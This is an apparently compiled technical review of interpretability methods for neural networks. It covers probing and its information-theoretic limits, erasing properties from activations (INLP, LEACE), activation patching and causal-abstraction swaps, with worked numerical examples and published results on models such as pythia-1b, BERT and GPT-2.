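H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property being probed, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They also conclude that whether a probe "learned the task" or "read the representation" is a false choice.

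The definition also undermines probing itself. By the data-processing inequality, processing a sentence can't add information about T. If different sentences always produce different activations, as they almost certainly do, an ideal decoder could recover the sentence from its activations, so the network loses no information either. A sentence and its activations in BERT therefore contain exactly the same amount of information about syntax. The same is true of pythia-1b, trained or not. The phrase contains the word "keys", so its activations as a whole contain the subject's number.

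Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information than the word alone. Yet the estimates of information about parts of speech were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and lower in some of the others, because the probes had too little training data to extract everything that was there. For grammatical relations, BERT's estimates were higher in every language, but by 12% at most. Pimentel and colleagues grant that a network may make information easier to extract, and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

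Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, take up that suggestion. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because the definition allows unlimited work on breaking the code. Likewise, a table that assigned a unique whole number to every sentence would contain as much information as BERT and be nearly useless. Hewitt and colleagues instead measure usable information, an idea they take from Xu and colleagues. They choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

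H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[R](Y)

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Y is the property, and f[R](Y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the correct value of Y. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input.

This answers the objection, but it makes every result relative to the chosen family. Baker and colleagues made the same point when they said that whether a state is usable depends on what reads it. A linear probe is convenient, but the relevant readers in pythia-1b are the model's own later attention heads and neurons, which may need less or more than a linear probe does.

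### Subtracting what a simpler source gives

Researchers often train one probe on a layer and another on the embeddings, then subtract the embeddings' score from the layer's. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead, using the example of a layer that records the part of speech only when a word is used in an unusual way. Few words are ambiguous, so the layer would score worse than the embeddings and the difference would be negative, even though the layer holds exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

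Their remedy, conditional probing, gives the baseline B to both probes:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is a probe's performance, and the square brackets mean the probe receives two lists of numbers joined end to end. The zeros replace the missing activation. The difference measures what R adds to B.

In ELMo, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less than it seemed. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers because the information that the embeddings already supplied was fading. Information from context lasted much longer.

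The same method helps when a probe may be reading a correlated property. For the number probe, the baseline could be the embedding of "cabinet", and anything the activation added would have to come from elsewhere in the phrase. If the researcher used the embedding of "keys" instead, the activation could not add anything, because that word already determines the subject's number. The method is also limited to correlated properties the researcher has thought of and can measure.

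### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. He works mostly with R², the share of the variation in a numerical target that a predictor accounts for. A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. The floor is the best R² that anyone could reach from some limited information O, which the researcher chooses to suit the question. The ceiling is the best that anyone could reach from the full input I:

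floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the variance that remains, on average, once O is known. The distance between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and a probe recovers some share of it:

share = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on small transformers that he trained to combine the results of imaginary studies. Each study reports an estimate of the same effect, along with a variance σᵢ² that measures the estimate's noise. Beyond this noise, the studies differ from one another by a hidden variance τ². The proper weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The floor used only the reported variances, and the ceiling used the estimates as well.

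Garg then changed the data so that noise within the studies outweighed the differences between them.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe's score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered a similar share of the headroom on both datasets, although its score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The share was (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01), or 78%, on the original data and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or 82%, on the shifted data. The noisier studies contained less information about τ², so even the best possible estimate from the input would have scored much lower. Conditional probing alone would have wrongly suggested that the representation breaks down on unfamiliar data, because with a linear probe the activation's added contribution fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

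These results don't show that the network predicted well after the change. On the original data, its prediction error was within 3% of that of an ideal method that is given τ², but on the shifted data it was more than twice the ideal method's. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the network isn't given τ², but part could arise because the network makes poor use of the information that the probe found.

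Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, on several real datasets. It scored 0.81 on one and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the shares of headroom were much closer, at 57% and 52%.

### Three claims about language models

Garg then re-examined published probes of language models and one probe of a network that plays the board game Othello. He computed the floors from short runs of letters or words in the input text. The true ceilings are unknown, so he set them to 1, which can only make the recovered share look smaller.

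Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Garg tested how well location could be predicted from place names alone, using runs of two to four letters, and reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes still closed 63–77% of the gap between these baselines and a perfect score, so the claim holds up for the world and the United States. For New York City it doesn't, because the baseline was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37) and the published scores were 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one. Borough names and numbers in the text could explain either score.

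Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent whether a statement is true. For most of their sets of statements, the wording gave Garg's predictors almost no help. The exceptions were two sets that compare numbers, where wording alone gave an accuracy of 0.97–0.99, so a probe trained and tested on either set is weak evidence that a model represents truth. Training a probe on one set and testing it on another gives much better evidence. Wording-based predictors trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, which is chance, while the published probes scored 0.97. This rules out wording as the explanation in this case, though perhaps not every other property that tends to accompany truth.

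Chen and colleagues reported probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94–0.98. A classifier given only the words of the conversations reached 0.92–0.98, and every published probe score lay within the classifier's margin of error. The conversations were role-played, and their text was written to reveal these attributes. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its user. New conversations in which the attributes were harder to guess from the words would leave more room for a probe to outperform the text classifier.

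Garg's paper is a single-author preprint, and his floors for language models are estimates. A better reader of the text would raise them and reduce the share that the probes recover. The floor also depends heavily on the choice of O. For subject-verb agreement, a floor based on the whole phrase would be perfect, because the phrase contains "keys", so no probe could beat it. A floor based on the last word alone would be at chance in a balanced set of phrases. The last word is the right choice for testing the claim that pythia-1b carries grammatical number from one word to another.

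### Predicting activations from properties

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how strongly a property shapes an activation. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) probed wav2vec2, a model of spoken language, and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These are different tasks with different numbers of possible answers, so the figures don't show that speaker identity shapes the activations more than speech sounds do.

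Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from a list of properties, including the sound signal, the speaker, the word and its grammatical role. They measure the variance that the properties leave unexplained (1 − R²), then remove one property, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise is what that property contributes beyond all the others, and these contributions are on the same scale.

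An encoding probe also helps separate correlated properties. Most words nearly always have the same grammatical category, so a probe that predicts categories may only be recognising words. If removing the category from an encoding probe's inputs leaves the error unchanged while removing the word increases it, the category adds nothing beyond what the word provides. Shen and colleagues found that grammatical and word-level properties each contributed independently. The effects of speaker identity varied strongly with a model's training objective and data.

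But a property can be important even if its contribution is small. In pythia-1b, grammatical number might account for a tiny part of the variance at "cabinet" and still determine the verb's form. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that because their method only observes activations, it can't establish what role a property plays in the model's computation.

### When a probe fails

A failed probe shows only that one kind of predictor, trained on one dataset, couldn't recover the property from one set of activations. Those activations may still contain the information in a form that the probe can't decode, just as the simple probe couldn't decode some of the grammatical structure in ELMo. The information may also be elsewhere in the network. If a probe for the subject's number fails at "cabinet" after layer 5, the number is still available at "keys", and attention can copy it from there in a later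 layer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from the step-by-step reasoning of Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model, into a run where the model had to answer directly, and recorded which activations led to the correct answer. On questions about causes, a linear probe couldn't tell the helpful activations from the others (AUROC 0.52). But the researchers also averaged the two groups separately for each question and used the averages to build a direction for that question. Turning the model's activation to point along this direction raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. The groups evidently differed within each question, but not in a way that a single linear probe could detect across all questions. Building the directions required knowing the correct answers, so the 86% doesn't measure what the model could do unaided.

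A negative result is more convincing if the same procedure succeeds elsewhere, for example at a later layer or on another property with a similar amount of data. How much a failure matters also depends on the claim. Yao and colleagues found that grammatical number passes through pythia-1b along a single direction, a format that a linear probe can read. If a linear probe with plenty of training phrases failed at "cabinet" immediately after layer 13, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that the model carries the subject's number there.

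## Testing use by removing the information

Probing leaves open whether pythia-1b uses the subject's number. One way to find out is to take the number out of the activation and see whether the model still prefers the right verb. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this idea into a procedure for language models. A careful version has five steps:

1. Train a probe to find the direction, or the set of directions (a subspace), that carries the property.
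2. Erase that direction or subspace from the activation while the network runs.
3. Train a new probe on the erased activations to confirm that it can't recover the property.
4. Measure how the network's behaviour changes.
5. Erase a random subspace of the same size and measure the change again.

After removing the information, researchers can train a new probe to check whether any of it remains. They can also remove a random subspace for comparison, because a drop in performance may come from general damage to the network rather than from the loss of the property.

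### Projecting out a direction

To erase a direction, a researcher measures how far the activation lies along it and subtracts that amount. If ŵ is the probe's list of weights, rescaled to have length one, the erased activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

For example, if h = (3, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), then h·ŵ = 2.6 and h′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product h′·ŵ is zero, as it would be for any starting activation, so the original probe gives the same answer for every phrase.

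A different probe may still succeed, because several directions can each carry part of the property. *Null It Out* (2020) deals with this by repetition, in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and continues until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value. The complete erasure is the product of the separate projections:

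h′ = P_m … P₁P₀h

For a property with two values, such as number, each round removes one direction. With more values, each round removes several.

*LEACE* (2023) reaches a similar result in one step, using averages instead of a series of classifiers. Let z be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. LEACE requires the erased activations to have zero covariance with z, which for a two-valued property means that plural and singular phrases have the same average activation. Of all the ways to achieve this by multiplying the activation by a matrix and adding a constant, it chooses the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance:

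h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how the entries vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the direction along which the two averages differ, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. If Σ has no inverse, a standard substitute for the inverse is used. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to the simple projection above when the activations average zero and already vary equally in every direction.

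After this erasure, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. But equal averages don't guarantee that the information has gone. For example, every singular phrase might have the value 0 along some direction, while two-thirds of plural phrases have −1 and the rest have 2. Both groups average 0, but the value still shows whether a phrase is singular or plural. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the AUROC of a linear score can stay above 0.5 when the averages are equal. In this example it is 0.67 if low values count as plural. A nonlinear probe is therefore a useful check after a linear erasure.

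### A value stored twice

Suppose an activation has just two entries, A and B, and both hold the subject's number n, which is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The activation is then (n, n). A probe that happens to read only A will be perfectly accurate, and projecting out its direction leaves (0, n). What this does to the verb depends on how the later layers compute their preference for "are" over "is":

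| How later layers compute the preference | Before erasure | After erasing A | After erasing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 2n | 0 | 0 |
| 2B | 2n | 2n | 0 |
| A + B | 2n | n | 0 |

All three networks rely entirely on the subject's number. Yet erasing A has no effect on the network that reads B, and the network that reads both still chooses the right verb every time. If the preference is the logarithm of the odds, the probability that the network reading both assigns to the right verb falls from 0.88 to 0.73, a change that accuracy alone doesn't reveal. A network can therefore use number even if erasing A leaves its accuracy unchanged.

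Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses the same two-entry activation to argue that erasing one direction can't test whether a network needs a piece of information. A probe trained afresh on (0, n) still reads the number from B without any loss. The network that reads A fails even though the number is still in its activation. Projecting out the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead gives (0, 0), which removes both copies at once. LEACE would find this direction because it starts from the difference between the averages, and INLP would find the second copy in its second round.

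The copies can also be in different parts of a network. In pythia-1b, erasing number just after layer 13 would not prevent the weaker head in layer 15 from adding it again. The researcher should therefore also train new probes after the later layers and repeat the erasure wherever number reappears.

### Refitting the probe in trained networks

Jiang trained small networks of five designs: transformers, two kinds of recurrent network, and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also updates a running state as it reads. Each network learned to track one of three things: whether the digits read so far contained an odd or even number of ones, how a series of moves had rearranged three objects, or how deeply a series of brackets was nested.

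Erasing the probe's direction rarely removed the information. In 58 of 60 trained networks, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On the odd–even and rearrangement tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance after the erasure, which might suggest that they didn't use the information. Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of task and design, the networks lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%.

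The bracket task produced the opposite pattern. Erasing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe did as well as before. Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether a network needs the information. That is right, but a large drop is still some evidence that the network uses it. Erasing random directions along which the activations varied about as much reduced accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the damage was specific to the probe's direction, as it would be for the network in the table that reads only A. That direction could still carry something else that the network also needs.

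Jiang's larger erasures were often incomplete as well. In 12 of the 15 combinations, some networks reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. One kind of recurrent network lost 96% of its above-chance accuracy on the odd–even task, although new probes could still read the answer 86% of the time. Results like this show that the network depends on the removed directions, but not what it would do without the information. Erasing information from larger networks is harder still. In Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size, both fine-tuned for these tasks, removing 256 of 768 directions brought the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

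In one small Mamba network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to chance on the odd–even task but did not hurt the network's performance. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form or reached the output by another route, so a complete linear erasure with no effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the property.

### Damage to other information

Large erasures carry the opposite risk, since they can lower accuracy even when the erased directions are random. On the bracket task, erasing 100 random directions removed 59% of the above-chance accuracy of Jiang's transformers, so the 93% loss from erasing the probe's directions is hard to interpret. The difference was much clearer with only 32 directions, where erasing the probe's directions caused an 83% loss and erasing random ones caused a 4% loss.

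Elazar and colleagues faced the same problem with BERT. They erased six linguistic properties from its final activations, which have 768 entries, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it was right 94% of the time. Its accuracy was this high because the word was visible in the input.

| Property erased | Directions | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy after (%) | After random erasure (%) |
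|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence that the model uses the property is good for parts of speech, because erasing them did far more damage than erasing random directions. The evidence is poor for grammatical relations, because erasing them deletes nearly the whole activation, which ruins word prediction regardless of which directions are deleted. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its training, accuracy was 4.7% whether they erased grammatical relations or random directions.

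Erasing a random subspace shows how much damage comes from the size of an erasure, but not whether the intended erasure also removed correlated properties. To test this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to BERT as an extra list of 32 numbers and retrained its final step. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, so losing the label could account for nearly all the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other information too. These figures slightly overstate the recovery, because retraining with the extra label improved even an undamaged BERT by three or four points.

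Phrase boundaries were easy to decode from BERT's final layer, but erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in an earlier layer. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by about one point more than a random erasure did, so even the narrower conclusion that phrase boundaries are unused at the final layer depends on the task.

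Smaller erasures tend to do less damage. Each round of INLP shortens the activation, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) warns that enough rounds would reduce it to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from word representations in two ways, with 35 rounds of INLP and with a single projection along the difference between two averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

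Erasure cannot separate some properties from each other. The SPLINCE method removes the covariance between a property and the activation while preserving the covariance between the activation and the task label. In the agreement pairs, however, the subject's number and the correct verb form always go together, so SPLINCE cannot do both.

Harding's use criterion requires a particular kind of effect, which helps to distinguish the loss of number information from general damage. If pythia-1b lost only the subject's number, it should get almost none of the agreement pairs right, but verbs as a group should remain as probable as before.

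### Readable but inert, and the reverse

Elazar and colleagues treat probing as the first stage of a removal test, reasoning that a network can't use information that a probe can't find. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a reason to doubt this. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes. This kind of network splits an image into patches and processes one token for each, along with an extra "CLS" token that collects information for the final answer. To test whether the network used the information in a token, they replaced the token's activation with its value from another image, a method called patching.

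In the middle layers, linear probes did poorly at reading the total count from a token that covered a shape, but replacing that token's activation with one from another image could change the network's answer from one to two, even when both images contained the same shape. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing them did not change the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, although that token affected the answer only near the end of the network.

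Huang and Chang suggest that attention reads from the shape tokens in the middle layers and has stopped doing so by the final ones. Part of this result follows from the design, since the classifier normally reads only the CLS token and can't receive information from the other tokens after the last layer. The middle-layer result is more surprising. When they patched tokens between images with more shapes, the answer moved towards the other image's count but often didn't reach it, so these tokens may carry only a rough count. A researcher who tested only the layers with the best probe scores would have tested the wrong ones.

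Speech models show a similar gap. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) asked five systems whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Across two collections of recordings, the systems' answers were right 47.4% of the time on average. A linear decoder trained on the systems' activations when they answered was right 75.2% of the time on speakers who were not in its training data.

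Much of this extra information was in directions that don't feed directly into the scores for the four possible answers. Peng and Nuchged replaced the values along four such directions with values from a recording of the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion. This changed the answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than swapping random directions did. Swapping the directions that do feed the scores changed it up to 36 points more often. The four directions that don't feed the scores directly therefore had little influence on the answers, though information about emotion that was spread over more directions, or combined nonlinearly, could still have had some.

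### Right in the activation, wrong in the answer

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, examined trials that a model got wrong. Their prompts gave values to keys, for example "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, added hundreds of tokens of filler, and then asked for the value of KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B answered with the wrong candidate word, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time. There were about 50 candidates, so chance was about 2%.

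That figure comes from the most favourable of four conditions. Doubling the filler to 512 tokens reduced it to 0.390. In a task that asked for the first of several values given to one key, it was 0.354 with the shorter filler and 0.124 with the longer. The baseline of 0.02, which assumes guessing among all 50 words, is also lenient. A probe that could identify which words the prompt had assigned, but not which one belonged to KEY1, would score much higher than that.

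Karim and colleagues describe such errors as cases where the answer is "present but not used". Their further claim that the model fails to route the answer to its output needs more evidence. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why with a network that has only two possible answers, 0 and 1. Let Z be the correct answer, let the final activation R equal Z, and let the network's scores for the two answers be

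S = (0, Z − 2)

If Z is 0, the scores for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and −2. If Z is 1, they are 0 and −1. The network picks the answer with the higher score, so it always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. The scores still identify Z perfectly, because the score for answer 1 is higher when Z is 1. Adding 1.5 to that score would make every answer right. So although a probe of R is right on every one of the network's errors, the network didn't lose the answer between its activation and its scores.

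The loss happens only when the network reduces two scores to one choice. In terms of the uncertainty that remains about Z,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | answer)

Comparing a probe with the network's answers measures how much decodable information is lost in total between the activation and the answers. To find out whether any of it was lost by the time the network computed its output scores, a researcher has to train a second decoder on those scores and compare it with the decoder trained on the activation.

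Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B, with prompts that paired six names with six tasks and then asked for one of the tasks. In one experiment, a probe recovered the right task on 95.3% of the trials that the fully trained model got wrong. In a separate comparison on 193 wrong answers, decoding from the activation had no detectable advantage over decoding from the scores. This doesn't show that the scores kept all the information, because each decoder had only 20 training examples per answer and was tested on a new wording of the prompt, and the two decoders were right on just 14% and 18% of the errors.

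Peng and Nuchged had enough data to separate the two kinds of loss. These are their results for three systems on one set of recordings:

| System | Its own answers | Best linear rule on the four scores | Linear decoder of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.703 | 0.900 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.871 |
| Phi-4-MM | 0.279 | 0.354 | 0.722 |

Qwen2-Audio resembles the two-answer example, because its scores contained most of the information but the usual rule of picking the highest score failed to use it. Phi-4-MM's four scores lacked most of the information that a decoder could find in its activation. Peng and Nuchged also estimated each system's overall bias toward each answer and adjusted the scores to cancel it. This correction used no emotion labels and raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points in all ten combinations of system and recordings.

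Information missing from the scores for a model's possible answers may still be present in its scores for other words. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models that process images and text to say in one word whether a certain object was in a picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores for "yes" and "no" contained almost no information about the object's colour. A decoder given the 30 to 40 highest scores identified the colour with an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the activations of the best layer. A claim that a network's output lost some information should therefore specify whether "output" means the chosen word, a few scores or all of them.

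### What follows when a network holds information but does not act on it

A researcher with results like these may conclude that a particular decoder can read the property from a particular activation, and that the network's answer didn't reflect the property on the trials tested. If erasing or swapping directions also had no effect, the answer didn't depend on those directions. The network may still use the information in another layer, on another task or in a nonlinear form. An intervention can also have an effect that is too small to change the answer. In Qwen2-Audio, swapping the selected directions at layer 20 moved the scores towards the other recording's emotion, but rarely far enough to change which score was highest.

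Peng and Nuchged obtained the 75.2% accuracy on emotion by combining the speech systems with decoders they trained on labelled recordings. This doesn't show that the systems could recognise emotions that well unaided, and Peng and Nuchged treat the figure as a reference point, not as performance the systems could attain. It does make it less likely that the errors arose because the information never reached the language model. It also suggests that retraining the last steps might help, though that would need to be tested separately.

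Researchers also need to be careful about which capacities they infer from an intervention that corrects a model's errors. Karim and colleagues restated the correct value every 128 tokens, and Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler. The model could evidently answer correctly when the value was nearby, but restating the value didn't test whether the model could use the original copy. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's activations towards the answer that their probe had decoded, which corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The later layers could respond to the information once it was amplified, but the capacity to answer those 174 questions belongs to the model with the probe attached.

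## Testing use by swapping one value for another

Erasing the subject's number should leave pythia-1b unable to choose between "is" and "are", but general damage to the model could do the same. Swapping one value for another should produce a specific new output, which damage is less likely to produce. If a researcher takes the value for number from "The key to the cabinet" and writes it into the model's activation for "The keys to the cabinet", the model should now prefer "is". If it doesn't, the test has failed, even if the swap had a large effect on the model's output.

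### Patching

*PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with three runs of a language model. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the first run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer in this context. Researchers usually repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and resample ablation among the method's other names.

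A patch may move the output only part of the way. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measures this as

recovery = (patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

The score could be how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". If it is −4 for the Colosseum, 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 2 after the patch, the patch has recovered 6 points of the 8-point difference between the two landmarks, or 75%. The 71% that Yao and colleagues reported for a single direction in pythia-1b is also a recovery percentage.

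If the output doesn't change after a patch, the activation may not carry the relevant information, or a second copy elsewhere may preserve the old answer. A successful patch doesn't show which information changed the output, because it moves everything in the activation. If the answer becomes "Paris", for example, the activation could have represented the tower, the city, the country or just the next word.

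### Making the same swap in an algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, state the hypothesis as an algorithm that the network might follow, with variables and rules for computing each one from the others. An alignment map pairs each variable with a part of the network's activations. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on a second input, does the same to the corresponding part of the activations, and compares the outputs of the algorithm and the network. If the outputs agree for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to these interventions as the network does.

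Consider a network that adds three numbers. The base input, which the network processes during the swap, is (1, 2, 3). The source input, which supplies the new value, is (4, 5, 7). Suppose a location in the network stores the sum of the first two numbers. The source gives that location the value 4 + 5 = 9, and the later layers add the base's third number, so the network should output 12. If the location stores the sum of the last two numbers, it receives 5 + 7 = 12, and adding the base's first number gives 13. Other hypotheses make their own predictions:

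| What the location stores | Value from the source | Still added from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | – | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| First number | 4 | 2 + 3 | 9 |
| Sum of the first two | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Sum of the first and third | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Sum of all three | 16 | – | 16 |

Erasing a value could show that the network no longer answers 6, but swapping it for another can show which wrong answer the network gives instead. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis about the first two numbers. An output of 13 is consistent with two hypotheses, so the researcher would need another source input to tell them apart.

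### From single swaps to an accuracy

The proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; L ← s) = A(b; V ← s)]

The sum runs over D, the set of pairs of a base b and a source s. N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on the base when the value at location L is replaced with its value on the source. A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on the base when the value of variable V is replaced with its value on the source. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

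Here are six swaps with invented results:

| Base | Source | Prediction if L stores the first two | Prediction if L stores the last two | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| (2, 2, 5) | (1, 3, 1) | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| (4, 1, 1) | (2, 8, 3) | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| (3, 5, 2) | (7, 8, 4) | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (6, 4, 2) | (8, 1, 4) | 11 | 11 | 11 |

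The hypothesis about the first two numbers has an IIA of 5/6, or 83%, and its rival has 2/6, or 33%. But the rival's only correct predictions are in the last two rows, where both hypotheses predict the same output. Without those rows, the scores are 75% and 0%. The predictions coincide whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount between base and source. Geiger and colleagues use the pair in the fifth row to explain the method, but it would be a poor choice for an experiment comparing these two hypotheses.

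With random digits from 0 to 9, the predictions match in only 6.7% of pairs. They match much more often when a network can give only two answers. If yes and no are equally likely, two unrelated hypotheses predict the same answer for about half of all swaps.

A swap is also uninformative if the algorithm predicts no change in the output. Replacing the first two numbers of (1, 2, 3) with those of (2, 1, 9) should still give 6, so a location that has no effect on the output would pass the test. Geiger and colleagues therefore focus on "impactful" pairs, for which the algorithm predicts a new output.

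Researchers used such swaps to study a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hypothesis was that a location in the network holds the logical relation between the adjective-noun phrases in the two sentences' objects, such as "odd idea" and "idea". The researchers swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples the model had answered correctly. Probes could read the relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

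Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, carried out the addition experiment on a real network. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tested the rival hypotheses at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine those two before it reaches the third. But no partial sum scored perfectly in those layers, so none fully describes how the network adds.

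The hypothesis that the network stores the total scored perfectly at every layer, including layers where the numbers were still separate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hypothesis with no intermediate steps is easy to satisfy. If a swap transfers everything about the source that matters to the answer, the network will output the source's total however it does the addition.

### Learning which directions to swap

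These tests assume that the researcher knows which part of an activation to swap. Individual neurons are often the wrong choice, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
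h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

Suppose h₁ stores the first input. The base (0, 1) gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should then change the output to yes, as if the input were (1, 1). But the swap gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network still outputs no.

The hypothesis fails only because the network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Swapping the first entry changes the base to (1, 1), and rotating it forward gives (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 1.88 and the answer is yes. The network stores the first input separately, along a direction that involves both neurons.

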